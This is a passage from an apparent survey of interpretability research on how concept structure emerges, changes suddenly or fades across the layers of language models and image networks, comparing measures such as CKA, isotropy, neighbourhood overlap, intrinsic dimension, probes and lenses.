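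Toxicity shows that a concept can appear well before its belief point. In Gemma-2-2B, that point is layer 22, where the model strengthens a toxicity signal it has had almost from the start. Probes detected toxicity in the early layers. Palit and colleagues also replaced the model's MLPs with a network of sparse features, which are units that each respond to a narrow range of inputs. Two features from the first layer, which respond to insults and expletives, predicted much of the toxicity score throughout the model.

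The features behind the scores also settled before the belief points. For one prompt per concept, the researchers listed the features that contributed to the score at each layer and compared the lists for neighbouring layers. The overlap was low at first and reached about 90% between layers 8 and 12. Some of this increase comes from the method, because the list for a deep layer can include features from all earlier layers. Still, a large jump in the score at layer 21 or 22 evidently doesn't require a new set of features.

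### Two peaks for relations and analogies

*Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) also provides evidence of multiple peaks. Bogdan gave two Llama models short texts such as "A church and organ" and trained classifiers at each layer to detect features of single objects, relations between two objects, and valid analogies among four. The classifiers used activations from the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output.

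In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, features of single objects were clearest at layers 2 to 7, relations at layers 8 to 12 and analogies at layers 10 to 15. This fits a gradual build-up from simple to complex properties, although the last two ranges overlap.

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, had two peaks for both relations and analogies. The first was at layers 12 to 16 (15 to 20% depth) and the second at layers 25 to 33 (31 to 41%), with a clear dip between them. All four experiments on short relations and analogies showed this pattern, and none of the experiments on the smaller model did. The second peak is at a similar relative depth to the smaller model's single peak for relations.

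The peaks were clearest in the outputs of attention and the MLP. A dip between these peaks may mean only that the layers there were adding something else to the residual stream, which could still contain the relation.

Bogdan has some evidence for this. In another test, Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after the relation or analogy and tested whether the classifiers could recover it from the last word of the filler. Information about the earlier text increased in the attention outputs during the dip and was clearest around layer 33. Bogdan speculates that the model may first work out a local relation and then combine it with the wider context. The finding also comes from only one large model, which differs from the small one in instruction training as well as size.

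The same data show why a jump between two neighbouring layers isn't necessarily a lasting change. In the second half of the 70B model, the accuracy of classifiers trained on attention outputs tended to rise at one layer and fall at the next, with a correlation of −0.33 between successive changes. Noise would do this too, since successive differences between independent random numbers have a correlation of −0.5. But the highs and lows tended to occur at the same layers in different experiments, with an average correlation of 0.31, which noise wouldn't explain. In the 3B model, that correlation was only 0.06. Attention layers in the large model therefore seem to alternate in what they add.

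### How averages can hide sudden changes

The curves in these studies average over many texts, which can hide sudden changes that happen at different layers in different texts. Suppose 100 texts express a concept, and their average position along the concept direction rises evenly from 0 to 1 over ten layers. Each text's position might rise by 0.1 at every layer, or ten texts might jump from 0 to 1 at the first of these layers, another ten at the next, and so on.

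In principle, the spread of the texts distinguishes the two cases. Halfway through, all the texts are near 0.5 in the gradual case, while in the sudden case half are at 0 and half are at 1. Separation depends only weakly on this difference, because it adds up the spread in all directions. If separation ends at 1, close to the peak for credibility in GPT-2 XL, it is 0.50 halfway through in the gradual case and 0.47 in the sudden one. This assumes that the texts without the concept stay where they are and that the rest of the spread is constant. With 250 pairs of texts, such a small difference would be easy to miss.

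Averaging can also create a double peak. Some texts might express credibility through a single word, and others only through the argument as a whole. If separation peaked early for the first kind and late for the second, the combined curve would have two peaks even though each text had only one. This could explain some of the regions that Henry found, and perhaps the two peaks in the large Llama model.

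Texts do seem to differ in timing. Belrose and colleagues found that models classify some examples correctly only in their later layers. Palit and colleagues compared prompts that the probe misclassified before the belief point but classified correctly at it with prompts that behaved differently. The switch at the belief point therefore didn't happen in every prompt. Belief points still come from average scores, so they can't show how abruptly a typical text changes.

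The same context also affects individual words differently. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five others that emphasized, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes. They measured how far and in what direction each prompt moved the word's representation. The most common direction of movement explained only 7 to 15% of the variance, so an average direction would not capture most of how any one word's representation moves.

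Some of these effects changed with depth. At 25% depth, context moved concrete words slightly less than abstract ones in all four models for which Hu and colleagues report this comparison. At 75% depth, it moved concrete words slightly more. Hu and colleagues measured only at 25, 50 and 75% depth, so this reversal could have been gradual or sudden.

A direct test would follow each text separately. We could find the layer at which each text's curve passes the halfway point, align the curves at that layer, and then average them. If this average were much steeper than the ordinary one, the ordinary average would be smoothing over sudden changes in individual texts. Noise could produce a false positive, because aligning random fluctuations at their largest step also creates a jump. To help avoid this, we could use one version of a text to find the halfway layer and a paraphrase to measure the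 size of the step there.

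## When does structure appear suddenly, and does the answer depend on the measure?

The clearest sudden transitions in language models occur on multiple-choice questions. Somewhere in the second half of the model, the representations of the prompt's last token split into groups by answer letter, often within a single layer. But these groups reflect the letter the model is about to produce, and there is evidence that models choose an option before they attach a letter to it. Whether a change looks sudden also depends on the measure. In one image network, linear CKA rises smoothly while each image's nearest neighbours change abruptly near the output.

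### Isotropy cliffs

Isotropy is how evenly variance is spread over the directions of activation space. In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) tracked it in five models on four multiple-choice benchmarks, with four prompt layouts and zero, two or four worked examples. They recorded the residual stream only at the last token, so massive activations on the first token aren't included in the comparison.

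Their measure, IsoScore, can be written in terms of the participation ratio R:

R = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

IsoScore = (R − 1) ÷ (n − 1)

The λs are the variances along the principal components, and n is the number of activations. If the variance is shared equally among 50 directions, R is 50. IsoScore was about 0.004 in the early layers and peaked at about 0.012. In a model with 4,096 activations, these scores are equivalent to an even spread over about 17 and 50 directions, respectively.

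After the peak, isotropy drops sharply from one layer to the next, which Coskun and colleagues call an isotropy cliff. CKA between the two layers dips at the same place, and the last-token representations form groups that match the correct answer letters. The table shows the change on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with four worked examples:

| Model | Transition (layers) | Relative depth | Early decoding | Cluster agreement | Correlation with accuracy |
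|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 to 17 | 53% | 0.47 to 0.89 | 0.25 to 0.62 | −0.82 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 to 15 | 54% | 0.29 to 0.71 | 0.08 to 0.39 | −0.92 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 18 to 19 | 59% | 0.58 to 0.78 | 0.31 to 0.61 | −0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23 to 24 | 67% | 0.33 to 0.96 | 0.16 to 0.88 | −0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26 to 27 | 75% | 0.26 to 0.68 | 0.19 to 0.78 | −0.78 |

Early decoding measures the accuracy of answers read directly from the intermediate layer, as with the logit lens. For cluster agreement, the researchers sorted the representations into four clusters without using the labels, then compared the clusters with the correct letters. They scored the agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance agreement.

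The last column gives the rank correlation between the change in log isotropy and accuracy across all 48 combinations of benchmark, layout and number of examples for each model. Over all five models the correlation was −0.84, so the models tended to answer more questions correctly when isotropy fell further. The change in intrinsic dimension was almost unrelated to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.03, and intrinsic dimension barely changed at the cliff.

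### Why some measures drop and others don't

Isotropy and CKA can fall while intrinsic dimension stays the same. Suppose, for example, that the texts at one layer have a variance of 1 in each of 50 directions, none of them related to the answer letter. At the next layer, those 50 directions are unchanged, but texts with different answer letters have moved apart into four groups. The centres of four groups fit in three dimensions, so this adds three directions, each with a variance of, say, 10.

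R then falls from 50 to 18. CKA between the two layers is 50 ÷ √(50 × 350) = 0.38, although the second layer still contains everything in the first. Estimates of intrinsic dimension use distances between near neighbours. Texts with the same letter haven't moved relative to one another, so each group still has 50 dimensions.

One change, in which the answer letter becomes a large part of the variance, can produce the fall in isotropy, the dip in CKA and the new clusters, so these are not three independent pieces of evidence.

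The size of the new component also matters. If the three new directions have a variance of 1 instead of 10, R rises only from 50 to 53, and CKA stays at 0.97. A probe could still identify the letter every time, because texts with the same letter share the same position along the three new directions. A probe can therefore become able to read the answer within one layer without an isotropy cliff.

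Something like this may happen on MMLU-Pro, the hardest of the four benchmarks. Isotropy on this benchmark rose or hardly changed at the selected layers in all five models. Qwen3-8B still answered about half the questions correctly, compared with 14% expected from guessing among the seven options. The difference between MMLU-Pro and the easier benchmarks also accounts for part of the correlation with accuracy.

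### How much happens in one step?

Coskun and colleagues chose the pairs of layers by looking for places where the isotropy, clustering and CKA curves change together, so it isn't surprising that the three changes coincide. They also note that Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B have several such shifts. The CKA formula they print isn't the standard one, which makes it hard to compare the size of their CKA dips with those in other studies.

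Their results for OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, provide a better test of suddenness because they include the layers before the cliff and the final accuracy. In the table, L is the last layer before the cliff, and all figures are percentages:

| Model | Early decoding at L − 1 | At L | At L + 1 | Final accuracy | Share of the gain from L made in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
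| Qwen3-8B | 26 | 27 | 82 | 86 | 94 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 30 | 35 | 65 | 69 | 89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 | 29 | 65 | 72 | 85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27 | 25 | 50 | 58 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26 | 27 | 35 | 79 | 15 |

In four of the models, one layer provides most of the gain and the steps just before it are small, so the transition is sudden. In Qwen2.5-3B, most of the gain comes later, but the agreement between the clusters and that model's own answers still rises from 0.11 to 0.58 at the cliff. The answers evidently form groups before the output matrix can decode them, so even clustering and early decoding can place the same transition at different layers.

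The cliff's position also seems to depend on the prompt, although Coskun and colleagues report that it occurs at the same place whatever the task or layout. When the question and options ran together in a paragraph, with no worked examples, isotropy in Qwen2.5-3B rose slightly between layers 26 and 27, and the model still answered 85% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly. Llama-3.1-8B behaved similarly and reached 79%. In these cases, the cliff may have moved to another layer or not occurred at all.

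### Removing the ten largest components

Coskun and colleagues tested whether models need the cliff by removing the ten largest principal components from the activations, which makes the remaining variance more even. They estimated the components from 4,000 OpenBookQA questions and tested the models on about 1,000 others.

Removing them just after the cliff destroyed the answer clusters in every model. Final accuracy fell from 79% to 41% in Qwen2.5-3B, from 69% to 35% in Mistral-7B, from 72% to 45% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 58% to 44% in Llama-3.2-3B. The same operation one layer earlier lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 7 points.

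This shows that the models need something in the ten components after the cliff, but not that they need low isotropy. The components that separate the letters are probably among the ten, so removing them deletes the answer as well as evening out the variance. The same removal one layer earlier also raised isotropy, though by less, and did little harm. A more specific test would shrink the large components without removing them, so that isotropy rose but the letters stayed readable.

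Qwen3-8B, which has the sharpest transition, lost only 3 points. The intervention removed its clusters, but they returned around layer 28, and early decoding recovered to about 0.8. So the model must have had the information it needed somewhere else, perhaps in the vectors of earlier tokens, which attention can read again.

### Choosing an option before its letter

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found such information in the same model in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*. They trained probes on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using 2,365 four-option questions from ARC-Easy. At the line break after the last option, before the prompt asks for an answer, the probes could identify the winning option in the middle layers. At the tokens of the answer prompt, probe accuracy stayed low until the later layers and then rose sharply.

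In those questions, option letters and positions always went together, so the probe could have been detecting either. To separate them, the researchers shuffled the letters without changing the order of the options. At the line break, the probe could no longer predict the correct letter at any layer, but it still identified the position of the winning option. At the answer tokens, it predicted the new letter almost perfectly in the late layers. The models seem to select an option first and attach the letter afterwards.

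The researchers then took the part of the activation that the probe reads in one prompt and copied it into another. Copying it at the line break had almost no effect on the answer, but copying it at the last token had a large effect. So although the probe can read the winning option's position at the line break, the direction it found there doesn't directly control which letter the model produces.

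Given these results, the isotropy cliff is evidence that the model groups texts by answer letter rather than by meaning. The cliff occurs at the last token, where "B" can stand for gravity in one question and photosynthesis in the next. The model's evaluation of the options builds up less abruptly. When Wong, Nouwen and Gatt probed whether each option was correct, accuracy was low in the early layers, rose through the middle layers and stayed high.

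Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, separate subject matter from answers more directly. They used 9,181 questions from MMLU, a benchmark with 57 subjects, and looked for density peaks in the model's representations of the last token. A density peak is a region where points are crowded together, with emptier space around it. With five worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B had 60 to 70 peaks in the first half of the model and 10 to 20 after layer 16.

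The early peaks correspond to subjects. At layer 4, 75 of 77 peaks drew more than 80% of their points from one subject, and agreement between the peaks and the 57 subjects reached 0.82. Some of this agreement may reflect shared wording, because all prompts on a subject contained the same five examples. Without the examples, agreement stayed below 0.27. Peaks for answer letters appeared only after the transition, and in the 8-billion-parameter model they were distinct mainly after fine-tuning on the task.

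For these prompts, the structure that most resembles a concept appears within the first few layers, long before the abrupt change in the middle. That change replaces an arrangement by subject with one suited to choosing a letter. The published curves average each pair of neighbouring layers, so the change may be sharper than it looks.

### The handover from context to prediction

Interventions provide separate evidence of a sudden change. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) gave 144 problems such as "Two months from January is" to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with one problem for every combination of starting month and interval.

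The researchers changed the residual stream in two ways. The input intervention acts on the token for the starting month. To turn January into February, it adds the difference between the average vectors for the two months at that layer. The output intervention acts on the prompt's last token and adds the difference between the average vector for prompts with one answer and the average vector for prompts with another. In both cases, they measured how far the model's output shifted from the old answer toward the new one.

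The input intervention worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and the output intervention in the last third. Changing the interval instead of the month gave the same result, as did problems about days of the week and hours on a clock. The layer where the two effects crossed differed between tasks by at most 2.5% of the model's depth.

In a 32-layer model, that is less than one layer. This shows that the crossing point is consistent, but the change could still be gradual. If one effect fell evenly over 20 layers while the other rose evenly, the two curves would still cross at one point. The claim of a sharp transition depends on how steep the curves are, which would be better measured by the number of layers over which each effect rises or falls.

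The handover also partly reflects where the information is. A change to the month token can affect the answer only if a later attention block carries it to the last token. Once the last token has that information, changing the month token no longer affects the answer. The output intervention can't work before then, because the last token's vector doesn't yet depend on the answer. If a few attention blocks move the information, the handover would be sharp even if the model had represented months in much the same way for many layers.

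The geometry changes more gradually. Haim and McNamee took 1,000 Wikipedia passages, all ending in a full stop, and tested whether passages with similar vectors at that last token also lead to similar next-token predictions. The correlation increased steadily with depth. For tokens that differed between passages, the angle between vectors was unrelated to the predictions in the early layers and became related only after the handover. Straight-line distance remained a poor measure of how similar the predictions were, because it also depends on the vectors' lengths.

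Changing only the length of a vector hardly affected the model's answer, but changing only the direction at the last token did change it in the late layers. Linear CKA and straight-line distance respond to both length and direction, so they can register changes that barely affect the prediction.

The Wikipedia experiment also suggests that isotropy cliffs aren't a general feature of these models. Haim and McNamee report the participation ratio, which contains the same information as IsoScore when the number of activations is fixed. At the final full stop, this ratio rose and fell in the early layers and then stabilised, with no cliff at the handover. Both studies include Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, though Haim and McNamee rescaled the vectors to equal length first. A likely reason for the difference is that multiple-choice prompts allow only a few answers, which can concentrate the variance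 in a few directions, while ordinary sentences can continue in many ways.

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* divides the layers into three phases instead of two. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained a separate map at each layer to predict the next token, then compared the directions the maps relied on most. In eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the first and last phases grew slowly with the number of layers, while the middle phase grew in proportion to it. Most of the extra layers in deeper models are therefore in the middle phase.

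### Same images, smooth CKA and abrupt neighbours

The best comparison of measures comes from image networks. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a thesis written in 2022, studied ResNet152, a network with about 150 layers that classifies photographs. The data were 90,000 images from 300 classes. Doimo's main measure was neighbourhood overlap:

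overlap = average over all images of (neighbours shared by the two layers ÷ k)

For each image, we list its k nearest images at each of two layers and count how many are on both lists. Doimo used k = 30. The measure depends only on which images are closest, so a few images with very large vectors affect only the neighbourhoods they belong to.

After the first layer, the overlap in neighbours between adjacent layers stayed at about 0.95 until layer 142, and half of an image's neighbours changed over 20 to 30 layers in the two central blocks. At layer 142, the overlap fell to 0.55 in a single step. The share of neighbours from the correct class was 0.10 at that layer and rose to 0.72 over the next few. Doimo compares this to nucleation, in which the first crystals form in a liquid and ordered regions then spread.

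The results for individual images support that comparison. At layer 142, most images had almost no neighbours from their own class. At layer 151, nearly all the neighbours of many images were from their own class, while other images still had almost none. If every image had changed gradually and at the same rate, most would have been in between.

Part of the abruptness comes from the architecture. ResNet152 reduces the resolution of its feature maps at a few fixed layers, and layer 142 is at one of these reductions. The Vision Transformer, which has 24 identical blocks and no such reductions, changed more gradually. Its share of same-class neighbours was about 0.4 halfway through, reached 0.58 by block 15 and ended at 0.75. Language models are also stacks of similar blocks, so the Vision Transformer may be a better guide to them than ResNet152.

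Doimo compared every layer of ResNet152 with the output layer, using 5,000 images. Linear CKA rose steadily from the early layers, while neighbourhood overlap stayed low and rose abruptly near the end. The network, images and reference layer were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the choice of measure.

This happens because the network has separated the images into two large groups, roughly animals and artefacts, by layer 97, but divides these into individual classes only after layer 142. Suppose the split between animals and artefacts accounts for 80% of the variance at both a middle layer and the output, and the other 20% is spread evenly over 100 directions at each layer, with no relation between the two sets. Linear CKA between the layers is then 0.999. But if there are 150 kinds of animal, and a dog's neighbours at the middle layer are a random sample of animals,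 fewer than 1% of them are dogs of the same breed. At the output, nearly all are. Neighbourhood overlap with the output therefore stays low until the individual classes form, although linear CKA is already high once the two large groups have formed.

In ResNet152, the accuracy of linear probes on the 300 classes rose almost linearly with depth, whereas clusters matching the classes appeared only in the last few layers, where gaps between the classes opened up suddenly. A probe uses labels to find a boundary, so it can separate two classes even when there is no gap between them, while a clustering method has to find the gap without labels.

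The difficulty of the task also affects how suddenly structure appears. Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on CIFAR-10, which has only ten image classes. When Doimo used that dataset, the share of same-class neighbours began to rise at layer 34 instead of layer 142 and grew more smoothly. Some of the contrast between early CKA studies and the nucleation result therefore comes from the dataset rather than the measure.

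### Kernel width

CKA can behave like a neighbour measure if we replace the inner product with a narrow RBF kernel, which counts only close pairs as similar. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) describes this version as a smoothed form of neighbourhood overlap and tests kernel widths from 0.1 to 2 times the average distance between an image and its nearest neighbour. Narrower kernels gave sharper transitions, and at 0.2 times that distance the CKA curve was close to the neighbourhood overlap curve.

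The same measure can show a gradual or a sudden change depending on the kernel width. Both results are valid, because a wide kernel compares the large groups and a narrow one compares the small groups. A study that reports only one width doesn't establish whether a transition would appear at the other scale.

Very narrow kernels can make CKA misleading. At a width of 0.2, two images separated by the average nearest-neighbour distance have a similarity of exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004, while an image's similarity with itself is 1. If all pairs were this dissimilar, each layer's similarity matrix would be almost an identity matrix, and ordinary CKA would be close to 1 for any two layers. The sharp curve must therefore depend on pairs much closer than this distance, or on a calculation that leaves out the diagonal. Reporting results for a range of widths, as Doimo did, helps guard against this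 problem, as does plotting neighbourhood overlap beside them.

### Seven measures and their verdicts

| Measure | What it responds to | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | The directions with the most variance | Smooth rise in ResNet152; a dip at isotropy cliffs |
| Narrow RBF CKA | Which examples are very close together | Abrupt rise near the output of ResNet152 |
| Neighbourhood overlap | Which examples are nearest, whatever the distance | Abrupt in ResNet152 |
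| Isotropy | How evenly variance is spread | Sudden drop on three of four multiple-choice benchmarks |
| Intrinsic dimension | How many coordinates describe the points locally | Little change at isotropy cliffs; a fall over three layers in Llama 3 8B |
| Linear probes | Whether a property can be read with the help of labels | Almost linear rise in ResNet152; a sharp late rise for answer letters |
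| Interventions | Whether changing an activation changes the output | Sharp handover about two-thirds of the way through |

The results come from different networks and tasks, so the table can't be used to rank the measures by sensitivity. Linear CKA missed the late change in ResNet152 because the new groups held little of the variance, but it dipped at the isotropy cliffs, where the ten largest components gained a much larger share of the variance. In Qwen3-8B, their share rose from 38% to 63% in one layer.

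### Which disagreements are real?

Most of these results differ because the methods measure different things. Linear CKA and neighbourhood overlap give different results for ResNet152 because large and small groups form at different depths. Probes and clustering differ because classes can be separable without a gap between them. In the month problems, interventions and geometry give different results because moving information between tokens and rearranging it are separate events.

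The disagreement about intrinsic dimension may be real. Coskun and colleagues found no significant change at the cliff between layers 16 and 17 of Llama-3.1-8B. Doimo and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension in Llama 3 8B, which has the same number of layers, peaked around layer 16 and fell sharply over the next three layers. One team's estimator compares the distances to the first and second nearest neighbours, and the other's compares the distances to the 16th and 32nd. A fall over three layers could also look small between any two adjacent layers. Running both estimators on the same activations would show whether the disagreement comes from the models or the methods.

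The teams also disagree about whether the answers form clusters. With four worked examples, Coskun and colleagues report an agreement of 0.62 between clusters and letters in Llama-3.1-8B. With up to five, Doimo and colleagues report less than 0.05 in Llama 3 8B. Coskun and colleagues used easier questions and set their clustering method to find exactly four groups. Doimo and colleagues used a method that estimates the number of groups from the data and requires a clear dip in density between them. Both results could be correct if the four letters occupy different regions that touch at the edges, because the answers would then become distinguishable at the cliff without forming separate clusters.

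A third open question is why the transition occurs at different depths. In Llama 3.1 8B, the isotropy cliff is at 53% of the depth, while the handover in the month problems is at about two-thirds. If both mark where the answer reaches the last token, the difference may arise because arithmetic takes more layers than choosing among options already in the prompt. Applying the two interventions to multiple-choice questions would test this explanation. If it is right, the handover should move to the layer of the cliff.

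## Where does concept structure peak, and why does it fade near the output?

Most measures of concept structure peak near the middle of a language model and fall in its last layers. The most likely reason is that the last layers rearrange texts by the token that comes next, and texts with the same meaning often need different next tokens. But structure can weaken without the model losing the information. Classifiers can often still detect sentiment or grammatical errors in the last layers about as well as in the middle.

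### A peak in intrinsic dimension

The evidence for a distinct middle phase comes partly from intrinsic dimension. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured it in OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, which all have 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer. They took 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three collections (novels, Wikipedia articles and the Pile) and recorded the last token's activations at every layer.

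The estimate depends on how quickly a point gains neighbours as we look further away from it. In a cloud with d dimensions and roughly even density, the number of points within a distance r grows in proportion to r to the power d. Doubling the number of neighbours therefore takes a radius 2^(1/d) times as large, which gives

d ≈ ln 2 ÷ ln(r₂ₖ ÷ rₖ)

where rₖ is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. If a point's 64th neighbour is 15% further away than its 32nd, d is about 5. If it is only 3.5% further away, d is about 20. The estimator that Cheng and colleagues used, GRIDE, finds the d that best fits these ratios across all the points. Very small neighbourhoods mostly reflect noise, and very large ones are distorted by the cloud's curvature, so the researchers looked for a range of k in which the estimate was stable. This was usually around 32, and halving or doubling it made little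 difference.

Intrinsic dimension was in the tens, far below the 4,096 dimensions of the models' hidden states. In four of the five models, the main peak began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. OPT's ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had another peak near the output, which was lower than the main one except in OLMo.

When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens in each collection, intrinsic dimension stayed low at every layer. Across Pythia's training checkpoints, the peak in intrinsic dimension grew. The peak therefore depends on both training and meaningful text.

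Cheng and colleagues also tested whether texts that are close together at one layer are close together at another. For each text, they found the nearest neighbour at one layer and checked where that neighbour ranked in closeness to the text at the other. The average rank, scaled so that 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means none, is called information imbalance. With 10,000 texts, a score of 0.1 means that the nearest neighbour at one layer is on average the 500th nearest at the other.

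A text's neighbours at the peak predicted its neighbours at the peak of other models well, but its neighbours at the same model's first layer poorly. Different models evidently arranged the texts in similar ways that no longer followed the surface form of the input. Linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of comments also first came close to their best accuracy at the peak.

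Models tended to predict the next token better when the peak began earlier. The rank correlation between the layer where the peak began and the model's average surprisal at the next token, where lower is better, was 0.65. Cheng and colleagues suggest that analyzing the text early leaves more layers for refining the prediction. However, the correlation comes from only 15 points, one for each combination of five models and three collections, so one unusual model such as OPT could strongly affect it.

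The researchers call the change a phase transition, in contrast to gradual refinement. This is doubtful by the tests used for other measures. The peak spans about 13 of 32 layers rather than one or two, and the researchers set its edges by convention. They put the end at an inflection point in the curve and the start at about the same height on the other side.

### Better embeddings from the middle layers

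In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested how useful each layer is in practice. They used each layer's output as an embedding, a single vector representing the whole text, and scored these embeddings on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark. The tasks included classifying texts, grouping them by topic and rating how similar two sentences are. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final one. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) tested three models on 32 tasks from the same benchmark and found a gain of at least 2%.

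These gains are slightly inflated, because the comparison uses the best-scoring of dozens of intermediate layers. But this selection wouldn't explain why the best layers tend to be near the middle.

Skean and colleagues think the middle layers do well because they compress the text, discarding noise and keeping what matters. Their evidence is a dip in matrix-based entropy in the middle of Pythia, which suggests that the middle layers are simple. This seems to contradict the peak in intrinsic dimension, which suggests that they are complex.

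The entropy measure compares the tokens within one text, while Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of thousands of texts. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues showed that a massive activation on the first token is enough to cause the entropy dip, which is the compressed phase in their mix-compress-refine account. During this dip, the last tokens of different texts can still differ in many ways.

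This weakens the case that compression makes the middle layers good embeddings. Skean and colleagues also report that entropy and their other measures are strongly related to task scores across the layers of Pythia 410M. But that model has only 24 layers, and any two smooth curves that bend in the middle will be related, whether or not one causes the other.

### Word meaning appears before a confident prediction

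Lad and colleagues compared where in the model meaning becomes readable with where the prediction forms. To test for meaning, they trained linear probes on pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "bank", to detect whether the word has the same sense in both. Probe accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell.

To study prediction, Lad and colleagues applied the logit lens at each layer and calculated the entropy of the resulting next-token probabilities. Entropy measures uncertainty, and is 0 bits if the model is certain of one token and about 15.6 bits if it considers 50,000 tokens equally likely. Entropy stayed high through the early and middle layers and began to fall steadily only around the midpoint. They conclude that the middle layers contain features of meaning that the model has not yet used for prediction.

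Both methods in this comparison have weaknesses. The probes reached only about 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, so the peak amounts to a few percentage points. The logit lens misses predictions that the output matrix can't yet decode, as Belrose and colleagues found in GPT-Neo.

Lombardo and colleagues checked how often the top candidate from a tuned lens, and from the logit lens, was the token that the model finally predicted in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models. In roughly the first fifth of the layers, the tuned lens's share of matches rose from 20 to 35%, while the logit lens's was about 1%. Over the middle layers, the tuned lens reached about 56% and the logit lens 3 to 10%.

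Prediction therefore starts much earlier than the logit lens suggests. Some correct early predictions may require little understanding, since the current word alone is often enough to guess the next one, as with "the" after "of". The logit lens shows when the prediction takes the form that the output matrix needs, which happens late.

### Three phases of next-token prediction

Lombardo and colleagues also used their lenses to find out which part of the residual stream contains the prediction. A tuned lens changes an activation vector h into

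h′ = h + Ah + b

before applying the output matrix. The matrix A and the vector b are learned separately for each layer, and if both are zero, the result is the ordinary logit lens. A responds strongly to some directions in h and hardly at all to others. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, ranks the directions by the strength of this response. Lombardo and colleagues kept the top few percent and treated them as the subspace from which the lens reads the prediction.

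They then compared the subspaces of neighbouring layers:

similarity = (cos θ₁ + cos θ₂ + … + cos θₖ) ÷ k

The θs are the principal angles between the two subspaces. θ₁ is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other, θ₂ is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to that first pair, and so on. For example, two planes that share a line and are tilted by 60 degrees have principal angles of 0 and 60 degrees, so their similarity is 0.75.

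The similarity rises with depth, levels off and then declines. On average, the rise takes up 20% of the layers, the plateau 59% and the descent 21%. The authors interpret the rise as the model assembling candidate tokens, the plateau as it increasingly favouring one of them, and the descent as it converting that token into a form the output matrix can use.

The number of phases comes from the method, which smooths each curve and places exactly one boundary in each half. It would divide any curve with a single hump into three, however gradual the changes were. Noise could also explain the descent. Near the output, the lens has little left to correct, so A should be small. The leading directions of a small matrix are hard to estimate, and estimation errors could make them differ between neighbouring layers.

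Other measurements support the idea that the last phase is different. The layers' updates to the residual stream become up to ten times as large, and in seven of the eight models they are concentrated in fewer directions. The logit lens, which is nearly useless in earlier layers, gives the final token 30 to 50% of the time in this phase.

For every ten extra layers in a deeper model, the plateau grows by about nine layers in Qwen2.5 and six in OLMo2, while the descent grows by at most one. The fade near the output may therefore take a roughly fixed number of layers. A six-layer descent would take up 21% of a 28-layer model but only 9% of a 64-layer one, so the same process can appear to start later in a deeper model when depth is measured as a fraction of total layers.

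### Why prediction would weaken concepts

The output matrix has a direction for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score depends on how far the final vector extends in that direction. If two texts continue with the same token, their final vectors must therefore be similar in the directions that affect the output, even if the texts are about different things. For example, a glowing film review and a weather report that both break off after "one of" will probably both continue with "the". The vectors for two reviews that share an opinion must move apart if one review continues with "film" and the other with "acting".

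Translation is a natural test because sentences in different languages can share a meaning but need different next tokens. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes results from Zada and colleagues in which the similarity between multilingual models' representations of different languages grew until about three quarters of the way through the models and then declined. This decline is what we would expect if the later layers convert meaning into next-token predictions.

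Two results from Cheng and colleagues also fit. A classifier became much worse at telling which words a sentence contained as intrinsic dimension rose, but tended to improve again after the peak. In the last layers, the arrangement of texts also became easier to predict from the first layer again. The representations seem to become more concrete as the model gets closer to predicting the next word.

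### How much does separation fall?

Henry measured the fade for each of 17 concepts in 28 base models. On average, a concept's separation was about 15% lower at the last layer than at its last peak (a ratio of 0.848). Some of this drop would occur even in a curve with no real trend, because a peak is by definition higher than the layers around it.

Henry had predicted that concepts would fade more if the output matrix gave similar directions to the words associated with them. The original test assumed that each concept had a single peak, but many have more than one. A later analysis looked only at the decline after the last peak. Across 182 measurements of seven concepts, this decline had a correlation of 0.173 with vocabulary clustering. The ratio had a correlation of −0.265 with the number of layers remaining after the last peak, so separation tended to fall further when that peak came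 earlier.

Both relationships are weak. Vocabulary clustering accounts for 3% of the variation and remaining depth for 7% (the squared correlations). The measurements also aren't independent, because the same models and concepts appear many times. Remaining depth would predict a larger fall under almost any explanation, since separation has more layers in which to change. These figures are compatible with a conversion to next-token prediction but provide little specific support for it.

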